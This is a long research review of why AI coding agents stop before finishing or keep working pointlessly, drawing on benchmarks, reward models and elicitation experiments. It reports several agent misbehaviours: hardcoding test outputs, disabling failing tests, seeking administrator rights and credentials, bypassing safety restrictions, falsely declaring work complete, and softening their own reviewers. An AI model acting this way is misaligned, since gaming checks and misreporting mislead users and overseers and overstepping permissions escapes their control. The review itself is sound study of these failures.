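The models in NL2Repo-Bench date from 2025. Newer ones took part in Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Marathon*, the paper behind the benchmark of very long tasks. Desai's team ran 13 combinations of model and scaffold on 20 tasks, five times each. A human expert would need an estimated 40 to 400 hours for each task, and the agents had 2 to 10 hours. GPT-5.5 then read the logs of failed runs on ten of the tasks and judged why each had failed. After excluding crashes and unclear cases, the researchers had 526 failures that they could attribute to the agent:

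| Main cause of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| The code did not work | 41.6% |
| The agent ran out of time | 31.4% |
| The agent tried to cheat the tests | 15.4% |
| The agent chose to end the run before completing the work | 7.6% |
| The agent checked its work inadequately | 4.0% |

Premature termination accounted for only 40 of the 526 failures, although the paper's abstract describes it as a frequent cause. Timeouts were about four times as common. GPT-5.5 in Codex had the highest share of premature terminations, at 15% of its failures.

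The 7.6% probably understates early stopping, because each failure received only one label. Code with unwritten functions, for instance, is labeled as not working, even if the agent submitted it with hours left. Some agents also gave up on the real task without ending the run. One GPT-5.5 run is labeled as cheating because, after about 500 steps on a C compiler, the agent stopped adding language features and began hardcoding the results that the visible tests expected.

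Opus 4.7 came much closer on the same task. Near the end of its time limit, its compiler passed 778 of 780 visible tests, and it submitted the result as final. It scored zero because the task requires every test to pass. But the agents did not know their time limits, so Opus 4.7 could not tell whether it had minutes or hours left to fix the last two failures.

Only some timeouts are cases of excessive persistence. Some agents were still making progress when the time ran out, and they needed longer or should have worked faster. Others were stuck, including one that made the same tool call 877 times in a row. That agent was running in Terminus 2, the open-source scaffold, which accounted for 63 of the 83 timeouts that the researchers examined closely. In Terminus 2, 32% of tool calls repeated an earlier call in the same run.

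Longer runs did not succeed more often. Desai and colleagues ranked the runs on each task by the number of tokens they used. The fifth that used the fewest tokens succeeded 11.3% of the time, and the fifth that used the most succeeded 8.3% of the time. This doesn't show that shortening runs would help, since an agent that finds a good solution quickly has less left to do. The scaffold also affects how long an agent works. GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens per run in Terminus 2 and 4.8 million in Codex.

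These failure shares come from the judgements of one AI model, which the researchers did not compare with another judge's. The ten tasks also include none of the product clones, such as the copy of Slack.

### Working on after the code is correct

On small tasks, agents often reach a correct solution and then keep working. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, measured this on SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks in which an agent fixes a reported problem in existing code. They saved the agent's patch (all its code changes so far) after every step. They tested every distinct patch against the benchmark's hidden tests only after the run ended, so the results could not influence the agent.

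If a run lasts S steps and the first correct patch appears at step F, the termination lag is S − F steps, and its share of the run is (S − F)/S. An agent that gets the code right at step 30 and stops at step 50 has a lag of 20 steps, or 40%. The core experiments covered two open models on two versions of the benchmark: Verified, which contains Python tasks, and Multilingual, which covers nine other languages or language ecosystems:

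| Model and benchmark | Tasks solved | First edit already correct | Median share of steps after the first correct patch | Correct patch finally broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 43.8% | 82% | 35% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 22.3% | 66% | 37% | 8% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 56.0% | 70% | 60% | 5% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 48.0% | 48% | 54% | 8% |

The third and fifth columns are shares of the runs that reached a correct patch at some point, and the fourth covers only those that also ended with one. Commercial models behaved similarly on Verified, with a median share of 54% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 36% for GPT-6 Luna. In the settings where the researchers sorted the later steps by type, agents spent 48–63% of them on checks such as running tests and 15–29% on reading and searching the code. Most correct patches stayed correct, but in 1–8% of the runs that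 had reached one, the agent broke it and submitted code that failed.

Stopping at the first correct patch would save all these steps and never break a working fix, but an agent can't see the hidden tests, so it doesn't know which patch that is. The simplest rule it could follow is to stop after its first edit. By a rough calculation from the table, that rule would cut Qwen3-Coder's solve rate on Verified from 44% to about 36%, and Laguna-XS.2's on Multilingual from 48% to about 25%.

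Whether another round of checking is worthwhile depends on how likely the patch is to be right already. Let p be that probability. Let r be the chance that another round repairs a wrong patch, and b the chance that it breaks a right one. Another round then changes the chance of success by

(1 − p) × r − p × b

Suppose another round of work has a 25% chance of fixing a wrong patch (r) and a 3% chance of breaking a correct one (b). If the agent is 80% sure its patch is correct, another round raises the chance of a correct patch by 2.6 percentage points. If it is 95% sure, another round lowers that chance by 1.6 points. The break-even confidence is r/(r + b), or about 89%, and it is lower if extra steps count against the agent.

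Agents can easily be too sure that their code is correct. On a SWE-Marathon task, Opus 4.7 ran its own test program, saw 34,212 passes and no failures, and submitted code that failed the official tests. Its program had accepted some cases that the official one rejected. Further work may also improve code in ways that hidden tests don't measure, for instance by removing temporary files. So the 35–60% is an upper limit on the waste, and some of those steps were reasonable precautions. Cim and colleagues also note that some verification is necessary because the agent has to rely on its own evidence.

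### Tasks that the agent cannot complete

If something outside the agent's control blocks a task, r is zero and more work can't help. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) creates such situations in a benchmark called ImpasseBench, which adds twelve kinds of fault to 102 ordinary repair tasks. Six are barriers that only outside help can remove, such as a source folder that the agent has no permission to change. Others prevent testing but allow useful edits, or clear up after one or two failed calls. An agent therefore does badly if it always gives up at the first error or never gives up.

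For each lasting fault, the researchers specified which observations would be enough to show that the agent was stuck. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in a folder that belonged to the administrator account. By the fifth step, the agent had seen who owned the folder, and the system had rejected both its edit and its attempt to change the permissions. The agent kept retrying, tried to gain administrator rights and disabled the failing test. It stopped only at the 80-step limit.

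Chen's team ran eight models, and on the six lasting barriers the agents gathered enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, by about step 7.5 on average. They then made an average of 39 more tool calls, and about a third of the runs reached the limit. The agents could have ended honestly at any time by submitting their work marked as unverified. A few retries make sense because some faults clear up, but 39 more calls are hard to justify.

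The models differed widely in how often they reached the limit. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra never did, and the two Qwen3-Coder models did in less than 1% of blocked runs. Kimi K2.5 reached it in more than 70% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in more than 60%. Gemini 3.5 Flash tried something unsafe in 18% of its blocked runs, such as guessing an administrator password or reading protected credentials. Across all the models, every unsafe request that Chen and colleagues detected on these barriers came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

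Agents gave up before gathering enough evidence in only 1.3% of blocked runs. When they were given a tool for asking a human for help, agents used it in ten runs, nine of them by Terra, to abandon tasks whose faults would have cleared after two failed calls.

### What developers report

In feedback collected by Anthropic, internal pilot users of Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly complained that the model hesitated too much and stopped early. Anthropic also considers it increasingly likely that its recent models notice relevant information and fail to mention it.

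Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on that document, reports that Anthropic drew on 886 real internal sessions and described six recurring kinds of failure in Mythos 5. The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort, presented guesses as facts, and bypassed safety restrictions when it should have stopped to consider why they were there. These examples don't show how often such failures happen, but they do suggest that a single instruction to be more persistent, or less, would not fix the model, because it checked too little and also pushed on when it should have stopped.

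Developers' descriptions may also understate the problem for users with unusual tasks. Greenblatt writes in the Redwood Research essay that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved much worse in his projects than he would have expected from their system cards. He attributes this partly to his unusual tasks and partly to Anthropic relying too heavily on its metrics and internal experience.

### Task size, checks and evidence of progress

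Some of the apparent conflict between these findings comes from which runs each team counted. Cim's team measured the lag only in runs that ended with a correct patch, so none of those agents had stopped too early. Desai's team classified only failures, which excludes any agent that kept working after solving a task. An agent that attempts 100 bug fixes could work too long on the 44 it solves and give up too soon on many of the other 56.

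Task size explains more of it. In many SWE-bench runs, a single edit was enough to fix the problem, so the agent had little to skip. A library or research project has dozens of parts, and an agent can leave several out and still write a convincing final report. Greenblatt saw early stopping mostly after an agent had done a lot of work. GPT-5's requests for confirmation came much sooner, so the length of a run can't explain every early stop.

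Agents are also more likely to finish when they can see what remains. When Ding and colleagues showed the tests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, its average pass rate rose from 40% to 59%, and the number of libraries that passed every test rose from 3 to 18. Some of that gain must come from the extra detail the tests gave about what to build. But agents sometimes stop despite visible failures. For example, Opus 4.7 submitted its compiler with two tests still failing.

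The fairest way to judge a stopping decision is by the evidence the agent had at the time. An agent that rechecks a correct patch may be unable to tell that it is correct, whereas an agent on its fortieth attempt to write to a locked folder has already seen why the attempt will fail. Opus 4.5 could usually say that its work was incomplete as soon as Greenblatt asked, so it probably had enough information to continue. Chen's team judged stopping decisions by this standard on small repairs with artificial faults. On large projects, researchers could mark whether the transcript already contained evidence of unfinished work when the agent stopped. This would separate skipped work from mistakes the agent could not have noticed.

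## Why would a trained model stop before the work is done?

AI companies publish little about how they train their coding models, so outsiders have to infer the causes of early stopping from the models' behaviour, the few training recipes developers have released, and experiments on smaller models. Researchers and users have proposed seven main causes. Several could operate at once, and some would lead to much the same behaviour.

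### Penalties on length, time or cost

Long runs are expensive, so developers often lower an agent's training score according to the tokens, tool calls or time it uses. Suppose that the quality of the work after t hours is

q(t) = 1 − exp(−t/τ)

In this model, quality after t hours is q(t) = 1 − exp(−t/τ), where τ sets the size of the task. The agent reaches about 63% quality after τ hours, and each further hour adds less than the one before. If training subtracts λ from the score for every hour, an agent that stops at time t scores q(t) − λt. Continuing raises the score as long as quality grows faster than λ per hour, which means (1/τ)·exp(−t/τ) > λ. The best stopping time is τ·ln(1/(λτ)), and the quality at that point is 1 − λτ. If λτ is 1 or more, any work lowers the score, so the best policy is not to start.

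The table compares an agent trained with λ = 0.02 per hour with a user who would accept a cost of only 0.002 per hour:

| Task size τ | Agent stops after | Quality reached | User would stop after | Quality the user wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 16 hours | 80% | 39 hours | 98% |
| 40 hours | 9 hours | 20% | 101 hours | 92% |
| 60 hours | does not start | 0% | 127 hours | 88% |

This model is an illustration that nobody has fitted to a real agent. It predicts that a penalty causing modest damage on small tasks will cause severe damage on large ones. The agent in the model even spends less time on the 40-hour task than on the 10-hour one, which fits the reports of early stopping on big projects. A real agent wouldn't have to calculate any of this, because training reinforces whatever stopping habits scored well, and those habits may carry over to tasks much larger than the ones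 it trained on.

Such penalties are in use, but their form varies. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the coding-product company Cursor, describes a nonlinear penalty on tokens, tool calls and turns, along with a penalty for leaving to-do items unfinished. *FrogNano* (2026) trains a small coding agent with a penalty that applies only to successful runs. A success earns 1 if it uses up to N tokens, and 1 − α·ln(n/N) if it uses a larger number n. With an α of 0.1, a success that uses 10N tokens still earns 0.77. Every failure earns zero regardless of length, so the agent gains nothing by giving up.

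A harsher reward rule can make giving up worthwhile. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* and trace it to the Kimi K3 model. A run earns 1 for success within budget, 0 for failure within budget, and −1 for going over budget, even if it succeeds. Suppose an agent could take one last long step that would finish the task in time with probability p and otherwise exceed the budget. Taking the step earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, while quitting earns 0, so the agent earns more on average by quitting if p is below 50%.

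Lamb and colleagues compared eleven training objectives on Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. The agents either completed requests by writing Python over several turns or moved through a simple grid world, and they saw each turn how much budget remained. Penalties for overspending trained them to adjust their spending to the stated budget and the difficulty of the task, even for budgets they had not seen in training. This is good evidence that a penalty can change when an agent stops. But the user in these experiments wanted the agent to respect the budget, so the results don't show that penalties cause agents to abandon work a user wants finished.

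A length limit in training can also shorten a model's work more than intended. *DLER* (2025) examines this for reasoning models that write a single answer. When any answer over the limit scored zero, all 16 attempts at many prompts failed, and the model learned mostly from short, easy prompts. Its answers settled at about 2,000 tokens, although the limit was 4,000.

Agents with budget to spare don't always use it. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), the scaffold showed agents at each step roughly how many tokens remained, and at the $50 limit they used 64.7% of the budget on average. They may have learned to save tokens, or they may have had nothing useful left to do. Within a given budget, they didn't score higher on tasks where they used more tokens.

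Stating a budget can also make agents stop sooner or keep going longer. Greenblatt found that his agents used a stated budget as an excuse to finish early. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents that kept querying a failing source tended to continue until the deadline when they had a stated budget.

The main evidence against this explanation is that agents often work too long. A penalty on every step should discourage them from rechecking a correct patch or retrying an impossible edit. A penalty like FrogNano's could allow both behaviours, because it doesn't apply to failures and applies to successes only beyond a set allowance. The explanation is therefore hard to refute unless the developer reveals which penalty it used.

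### Scaffolds that handled a full context window badly

If a scaffold can't compact an agent's history, the agent may lose the whole task when its context window fills. Suppose an agent near the limit could submit a partial result now and score 0.6. If it continues, it has a 50% chance of finishing and scoring 1, and a 50% chance of hitting the limit and scoring 0. Submitting now scores higher on average, so training in such a scaffold would reinforce submitting unfinished work near the limit. The agent might keep this habit in a product where compaction works well.

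Some coding scaffolds have had no way to deal with a full context window. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, found approaches ranging from no context management to compaction that the model starts itself. Under FrogNano's reward scheme, a correct solution earns only 0.5 if the run hits a context, turn or time limit.

This explanation predicts that stopping will depend on how much room the agent appears to have left, even when the remaining work is the same. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes something close to an experiment on this with Devin, the company's coding agent. Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it appeared to be near the end of its context window, even with plenty of room left, and it consistently underestimated its remaining tokens. Cognition then turned on a window of a million tokens but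 capped use at 200,000, and the model went back to working normally even though it couldn't use the extra room. Cognition doesn't give completion rates for the two settings, but this is the most direct evidence for any of the seven causes.

Newer models still differ in how they react to a nearly full context window. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) tested four models on document research and machine-learning competitions. Each model had a tool for summarising parts of its own history and received a warning as it approached the limit. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 mostly returned a final answer after the warning. GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly summarised their history and continued.

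Opus 5.5 used the tool for compacting its own history in 4% of tasks, compared with 42–53% for the other models. At small context limits, it also scored worse than when the scaffold compacted its history automatically. However, the models had been prompted to consider compacting only when the window was 85% full. Without that instruction, Opus 5.5 used the tool regularly and early, typically when it had filled 16% of a 128,000-token limit. It evidently could compact its own history, but the wording of the prompt strongly affected whether it did.

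Users call this behaviour context anxiety. Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, studied it with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes at least 2^n − 1 moves with n disks. The largest version had 12 disks and needed 4,095 moves, which was within the models' token limits. The researchers counted failures in which a model gave up, claiming the task exceeded its limits, separately from those in which it tried and made a mistake. Giving up accounted for 73.4% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures, 10.7% of Sonnet 4.5's and 5.1% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

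Models overestimated the tokens they had used by about 24% when they showed this behaviour, and underestimated them by 19% when they didn't. Igbinedion and colleagues think that overestimating leads a model to give up, but they asked for the estimate only after the model had answered, so giving up might have influenced the estimate instead. Their stronger result is that fine-tuning a model on correct solutions with no sign of the behaviour reduced it by more than half. This also improved accuracy more than fine-tuning on all correct solutions did. In this puzzle, at least, much of the giving up was a habit that a little training could change.

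This explanation fits Opus 4.6 less well, because the model tends to stop hundreds of thousands of tokens before its context window is full. It may have learned to stop early in shorter windows, but then the explanation no longer predicts when it will stop. Stopping before a risky compaction could even be sensible, but Greenblatt would still want the agent to give that as its reason. His agents claimed to be done instead.

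### Graders that check only part of the task

A training task may ask for ten things but have a grader that checks only six. An agent that skips the other four gets the same score for less work. Incomplete grading also makes a time penalty more damaging. If the grader detects only a share c of the quality, the reward in the earlier model becomes c·q(t) − λt, and the agent stops at a quality of 1 − λτ/c. For the 10-hour task, a grader that detects half of the quality lowers the agent's final quality from 80% to 60%.

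In the Redwood Research essay on misalignment, Greenblatt guesses that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded models for skipping parts that might visibly fail and for not mentioning that they had. He once asked Opus 4.5 to make a program asynchronous, so that it could do other work while waiting and users could interrupt it. The model added asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones, and it didn't implement the interruptions or test the new code. The existing tests still passed because the code they covered hadn't changed. In its report, the model described all this as an "additive approach".

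An agent might also try to guess what the grader will check. In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu describes this from experience training large agents. In its written reasoning, the agent considered which tests the evaluation would probably run. It then wrote a couple of easy tests and ended the task as soon as they passed.

Fu distinguishes this from reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a loophole, for example by editing the tests or hardcoding the expected results. The agent Fu describes does honest work on a small part of the task and considers the task finished when its own easy tests pass. In a simple example Fu takes from Google DeepMind's research on a training method called MONA, an agent tests only that a function returns an empty list when given one, then writes a function that always returns an empty list. In Fu's experience, such behaviour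 tends to get worse as models become larger and more capable.

Researchers can test whether a model acts on its beliefs about a grader by changing those beliefs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task, and the other's described a grader that rewards honesty. Both copies then got a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

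Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training that aimed only at capability. In a late version, the copy trained to believe that the grader rewards completion broke the promise 87% of the time, and the other copy broke it 9% of the time. In an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. So the late version's behaviour depended much more on its beliefs about the grader. The experiment measured broken promises, so it doesn't show that similar beliefs cause early stopping.

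In ordinary use, agents probably suspect a test too rarely for that suspicion to explain much of their corner-cutting. Fu cites OpenAI figures in which GPT-5 treated about 10% of representative production conversations as possible evaluations, and GPT-5.1 about 4%. But an agent that formed the habit of cutting corners during training can do so without suspecting a test. An agent may also stop early because it overrates its progress. *NL2Repo-Bench* attributes Qwen3-Thinking's many early finishes to overconfidence produced by the model's own reasoning.

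### One wrong decision ends the run

Even an unbiased agent could stop early too often, because it can reconsider after wrongly deciding to continue, with only some wasted effort, but wrongly deciding to stop ends the run. Suppose an agent reaches 100 points at which it might declare the work complete, and has a 2% chance of wrongly doing so at each. Only about 13% of runs (0.98^100) would get past all of them. For 90% to do so, the chance at each point would have to be about 0.1%.

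If a model had a constant 2% chance of stopping at each decision, long tasks would suffer most, as they do. But the stops would also be spread over the whole run, and half of the runs would have ended by about the 34th decision. Opus 4.5 instead tended to stop just before its context window filled, which suggests that something made stopping more likely at that point.

Greenblatt doubts that this asymmetry explains most early stopping. He has told agents very explicitly to be thorough and still sees them stop early, and he hasn't seen agents be far too thorough. But on small repairs, Cim and colleagues found that agents did a lot of work after the first correct patch, so agents can err in both directions. That weakens Greenblatt's argument somewhat. Chance is a poorer explanation for the cases where his agents found that their stopping condition was unmet and stopped anyway.

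### Write-ups, loops and stories

When several agent instances work on a project, one that has finished its own part may wrongly write that the whole project is complete. Later instances may believe this even when they see evidence against it. If each of ten handoffs had a 5% chance of introducing such a claim, and nobody corrected it, about 40% of projects would end up with one.

Greenblatt has often seen claims that the work is done persist, but he doesn't know why the opposite claim, that much work remains, wouldn't spread just as well. One possible reason is that an agent told that work remains will test the claim by trying to do the work, while an agent told that the work is done is less likely to do the work that would disprove it. Write-ups probably make early stopping worse, but they can't be its original cause, because single agents on small projects also stop early.

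A model may also stop early because it was trained to avoid endless loops. Developers don't want an agent to repeat the same failed command, but a model that learns not to do this might avoid all repetition, including useful rounds of small improvements. This would explain why some agents quit after a stretch without progress. Greenblatt has occasionally seen agents go out of their way to avoid loops, but the evidence for this explanation is weak. Cost penalties could also explain why agents stop when progress slows, and some agents still get stuck repeating themselves.

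The last proposed cause is the text used in pretraining. Stories, tutorials and project reports usually reach an ending, so a statement that everything works is a likely continuation after a long record of progress. Cognition noticed that Sonnet 4.5 wrote more summaries near the end of its context window, and in ordinary documents a summary often comes just before the end.

Stories in the training text are probably not the main cause, because models that learned from broadly similar text behave differently. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that act on behalf of patients, 71% of incomplete runs ended because the agent declared itself finished with required work still open. But Gemini 3.7 Flash never reached the limit of 150 actions in an incomplete run, while Inkling used all 150 in 54% of its runs. Later training or the scaffold must greatly change any tendency that models pick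 up from stories.

### Experiments that could separate the causes

Most of these explanations imply that early stopping gets worse on long tasks, so measuring it on more long tasks won't distinguish between them. A better approach is to change one suspected cause and keep everything else the same, including the work and the true budget.

| Change | Result that would support the cause |
|---|---|
| Train copies of one model with different cost penalties | Higher penalties leave more work undone, especially on large tasks |
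| Announce a larger context window but keep the same limit on use | The agent continues past its usual stopping point |
| Fine-tune one copy to believe that the grader checks every requirement, and another that it checks only the report | The first copy completes more |
| Require two independent decisions before the run can end | Early stops almost disappear if they are random errors |
| Remove claims of completion from write-ups before a handoff | The next instance finds and resumes the missing work |
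| Make tool results look more or less repetitive at the same rate of progress | Agents stop sooner when the results look repetitive |
| Rewrite summaries and other signs of an ending in the history | Agents continue when the record reads as unfinished |

Cognition has tried the second change informally. The third would use Højmark's method and need only new invented documents and a task with many separate requirements. The fourth would require two decisions to stop. If the 2% errors were independent, this would reduce the chance of stopping early at each point to 0.04%, and about 96% of runs would continue past 100 points. If most runs still ended early, the two decisions would probably share a bias that repeated sampling can't remove.

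The first experiment is the most important. It is also the hardest for outsiders because it requires control over training. Lamb's team has shown that it is feasible on small models. One could also reverse the penalty, as *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) does for reasoning models. That method deducts points from wrong answers that are shorter than a target length, in proportion to the shortfall. An agent trained in a similar way would lose points for giving up early on unfinished work. If the agent then completed more of a large project, that would show that rewards can control early stopping, but it wouldn't prove that a length penalty originally caused the problem.

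### Is it a failure of capability or of alignment?

Greenblatt considers early stopping a form of misalignment, meaning that the model isn't really trying to do what the user asked. He suspects the cause is a collection of learned habits that make work look successful, rather than a coherent hidden goal or deliberate sabotage. His strongest evidence is that as soon as he asked, Opus 4.5 usually admitted that it hadn't finished.

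The question may have prompted the answer, though. In the same Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt mentions an AI that took a request to look for issues as a hint that there was one, and repeatedly asked him where it was. A fair test would also ask agents that had finished their work whether it was complete. If they said no too, the admission would be very weak evidence that the work was unfinished.

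Those who see a capability problem can argue that an agent doing its best to follow instructions may still stop early because it misjudges how much work remains or how many tokens it needs. Greenblatt admits that in many of his examples it isn't clear how much of the problem is alignment and how much is capability. Even the asynchronous program is ambiguous, because the agent may have been reluctant to change existing tests if its training had punished that as cheating.

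Part of the dispute is about what to call the failure. In the length-penalty model, an agent trained with λ = 0.02 can do the remaining work, but it has learned to give the user's result too little weight relative to the length penalty. That is a failure of alignment in Greenblatt's sense, though a developer might call it a badly tuned setting. Random errors at each decision point are more naturally called a failure of capability. Cognition's result suggests that Sonnet 4.5 has a learned habit of stopping early, since a larger advertised window gave the model no new skill. Opus 4.5's quick admissions also suggest a learned habit, but they are weaker evidence until someone runs the fair test.

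If models stop early mainly because they judge their progress poorly, general improvements in future models should reduce early stopping on all kinds of work. If the main cause is the rewards used in training, improvement depends on graders that can recognise unfinished work, which are difficult to build for tasks that are hard to check. In April 2026, Greenblatt gave about a 45% chance that the behaviour he described would almost completely disappear within a year on tasks like his. He thought it very likely that something similar would persist on tasks where human experts disagree about what counts as good work.

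## What gets more work out of an agent, and what fails?

Most people who use a coding agent can't retrain it, so they have to change its prompt or scaffold to get more work out of it. The most informative controlled test of such changes is Fulcrum Research's *Agents are under-elicited* (June 2026). Its task is unrelated to software, but an agent can measure its own progress on it and keep improving until its budget runs out.

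### An agent that learns a judge's taste

The agent has to write instructions for composing poems. Another model follows them to write poems on given topics, and a judge model scores each poem with a rubric the agent can't see. Each scored poem uses one label, and the agent has a fixed number of labels. It can submit new instructions any number of times and choose how many poems the judge scores each time. Scoring fewer poems uses fewer labels but gives a noisier average. At the end, the agent hands in its best instructions, and the judge scores poems written from them on new topics.

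Fulcrum Research's *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, which introduced the task, describes rubrics modelled on the styles of poets such as Milton. Each rubric adds up points for separate features, so an agent that discovers one feature sees its score rise. Because some judges are harsher than others, Fulcrum puts the scores on a common scale:

score = (S − S₀) / (S₁ − S₀)

S is the judge's average score for the agent's poems, S₀ the average with no guidance, and S₁ the average when the poem writer can see the rubric. If poems average 3 points without guidance and 8 with the rubric, an agent whose poems average 5.5 earns 0.5. The score can exceed 1 because seeing the rubric doesn't guarantee the best poems.

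Claude Opus 4.6 was both the agent and the judge in most of the experiments, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the poems. Fulcrum used five hidden judges and ran every condition several times with each one.

It split performance into propensity, which is how much of the budget the agent uses before it stops, and efficiency, which is how much the score rises per label. In the library migration, propensity would be the share of the $100 the agent spends, and efficiency would be the number of files it converts correctly per dollar.

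By default, agents with larger label budgets used more labels but a smaller share of the budget. With 10,000 labels available, they stopped after 2,600 on average and scored 0.47. With the best combination of prompt and scaffold, they used 9,800 and scored 0.85, an elicitation gap of 0.38. Fulcrum found that elicitation roughly doubled the score at smaller budgets too.

Overall, the longer runs gained less per thousand labels (about 0.09, compared with 0.18) because later improvements are harder to find. Fulcrum therefore compares the two methods at the same number of labels. The elicited agents were ahead in that comparison, so they learned more from each label as well as working longer.

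### Telling the agent that a high score is reachable

Fulcrum tried two additions to the prompt, neither of which mentioned poetry. In one, Fulcrum told the agent that it could learn the task from the feedback, that near-perfect instructions existed, and that a score of about 4 on the judge's scale was far below the 9 or so it could reach. In the other, Fulcrum advised the agent to keep looking for different hypotheses, inspect high- and low-scoring examples, and run controlled comparisons. Fulcrum says the statement about reachable scores in particular had a substantial effect. With GPT-5.5 as the agent and 1,000 labels, that statement alone raised the score from 0.133 to 0.412.

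The prompt did not make agents use more labels. At the largest budget, Opus 4.6 stopped slightly sooner with the full prompt, but it used about 1.3 times as many tokens and reached a higher score. It evidently spent more effort working out what each batch of scores meant.

The statement gave the agent a fact about the task, which a neutral reminder such as "did you finish?" would not do. Fulcrum had written the rubrics, so it knew that high scores were possible. A developer who wants a program to run faster often doesn't know whether a tenfold speedup is possible, and wrongly telling an agent that it is could keep the agent working towards an impossible target.

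### Making the agent continue

The simplest way to raise propensity is to keep the agent from stopping. In Fulcrum's "work harder" loop, the scaffold saved each final submission and prompted the agent to brainstorm and keep improving. In 13 of 15 runs with 10,000 labels, the agent later claimed it had reached a plateau or run out of ideas. It kept answering messages but stopped buying labels, with more than half the budget left on average. One agent called its submission optimal at a score of 4.125 on the judge's scale.

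Requiring agents to use most of their labels also backfired. When the scaffold told agents that the final evaluation would unlock after they had used 95% of the labels, they used them, but late in the run they resubmitted old instructions in very large batches just to reach the threshold. A coding agent under a similar spending rule could rerun the same test suite until the money was gone.

Shortening the agent's context worked much better. In the handoff condition, a fresh instance took over the workspace whenever the agent submitted. It received the saved instructions, a summary from the previous instance and all the earlier evaluation files. In the compaction condition, the scaffold summarised the agent's history every 40,000 tokens and left only about the latest 5,000 intact. Combining either method with the prompt produced the highest scores. Handoffs also helped without the prompt,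 though less.

Resets also improved efficiency. With 1,000 labels, agents already used nearly the whole budget, so resets could do little to raise their propensity to use more. Fulcrum split the budget among five agents in turn, telling each that it had 200 labels and replacing it with a fresh agent once it had used them. The score rose with the same total number of labels. With only 100 labels, starting a fresh agent every 10 labels worked better than every 20, and both worked better than no resets.

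At the 1,000-label budget, agents with handoffs or frequent compaction used about 2.4 times as many tokens as agents with the prompt alone. They improved at about the same rate per token but kept going for longer. The resets therefore led agents to think more per label, and someone who pays mainly for tokens would benefit less than the comparison at equal labels suggests.

Two more elaborate ideas did not help. One was a manager agent that divided the budget among other agents and reviewed their experiments. The other was a long, general passage in the system prompt about what it means to really try. Fulcrum notes that either might work with more development.

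### How far the poetry results carry over

The experiment covers one family of tasks and five judges, and none of the work is software engineering. Optimising a program's speed is fairly similar to the experiment's tasks, since the agent can also try something, measure the result and try again. The library migration is less similar, because an agent could skip 80 of the 140 files without saying so, while an agent writing instructions for poems has no such list to work through. The experiment therefore can't show whether handoffs would prevent skipped work. Fulcrum Research calls the results an existence proof that such methods can have large effects, and hasn't yet tested the methods in real settings.

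A newer model did not clearly remove the problem. In Fulcrum Research's tests, Claude Fable 5 beat every other model at smaller label budgets, but it did not improve further at the largest budget, where its performance was close to that of Opus 4.6.

### Greenblatt's countermeasures on real projects

In the Redwood Research essay on misalignment, Greenblatt describes adding one countermeasure after another to deal with skipped work, a problem that the poetry task doesn't include.

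He began with a written skill, a file of instructions that told the agent to work thoroughly and overcome its bias towards stopping early. Opus 4.5 often ignored it. Next he required an exit checklist, which made the agent review whether it had followed its instructions. This helped somewhat, and more so when the agent also had to start a separate reviewer, but the agent often responded to the reviewer's complaints with excuses.

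The agent didn't follow the checklist reliably until Greenblatt added a stop hook, a script that runs when an agent tries to end its session and can send it back to work. To end the session, the agent had to print a set sentence declaring that it had thoroughly completed the task and the whole checklist. It sometimes printed the sentence when the declaration was plainly false.

Greenblatt's agent would fix some of the problems it found at one step of the checklist and skip the remaining steps, so he made it restart the checklist after every fix. It would also record problems as future work, so he insisted that it fix them instead of documenting them, which helped but did not fully stop this. He also removed any hint that speed mattered, and he suggests setting stated budgets higher than one would otherwise want.

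The last addition was a planning agent outside the worker's session. It divides the project into smaller tasks, checks what each worker has done, and creates a new task for anything missing, which a fresh worker can take over. Sometimes he had several agents attempt a task in parallel and asked a reviewer to choose the best version.

This setup mostly solved the problem, but it made the work slower and more bloated. Reviewers remained a weak point, partly because workers who launched their own reviewers sometimes wrote instructions that led to a milder review. Runs that cheated achieved less but looked better, so a reviewer's rating could be a poor guide to progress. Greenblatt improved the reviews by telling reviewers to distrust existing write-ups and naming the kind of cheating to look for, though some reviewers still missed it.

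A countermeasure can also stop being useful. Greenblatt thinks a very thorough checklist made Opus 4.6's results worse overall, because the model spent too much time going through the steps unproductively. Without one, it still skipped work. He found no wording that reliably avoided both problems, so he settled on a shorter checklist and added checks to the outer scaffold.

He did not test each measure separately, so how much each one contributed is unknown. In his experience, as in Fulcrum's experiment, general instructions to try harder helped little, and starting fresh instances with a record of the earlier work helped much more.

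He still expects a little human attention to help a lot. In the Redwood Research essay on massive software tasks, he suggests that a person spend about 15 minutes a day giving the agents tips, because the agents lose sight of the larger aim and make mistakes that are obvious even to someone who barely knows the project. But he finds the agents only moderately good at using the tips.

### Repeating the same prompt

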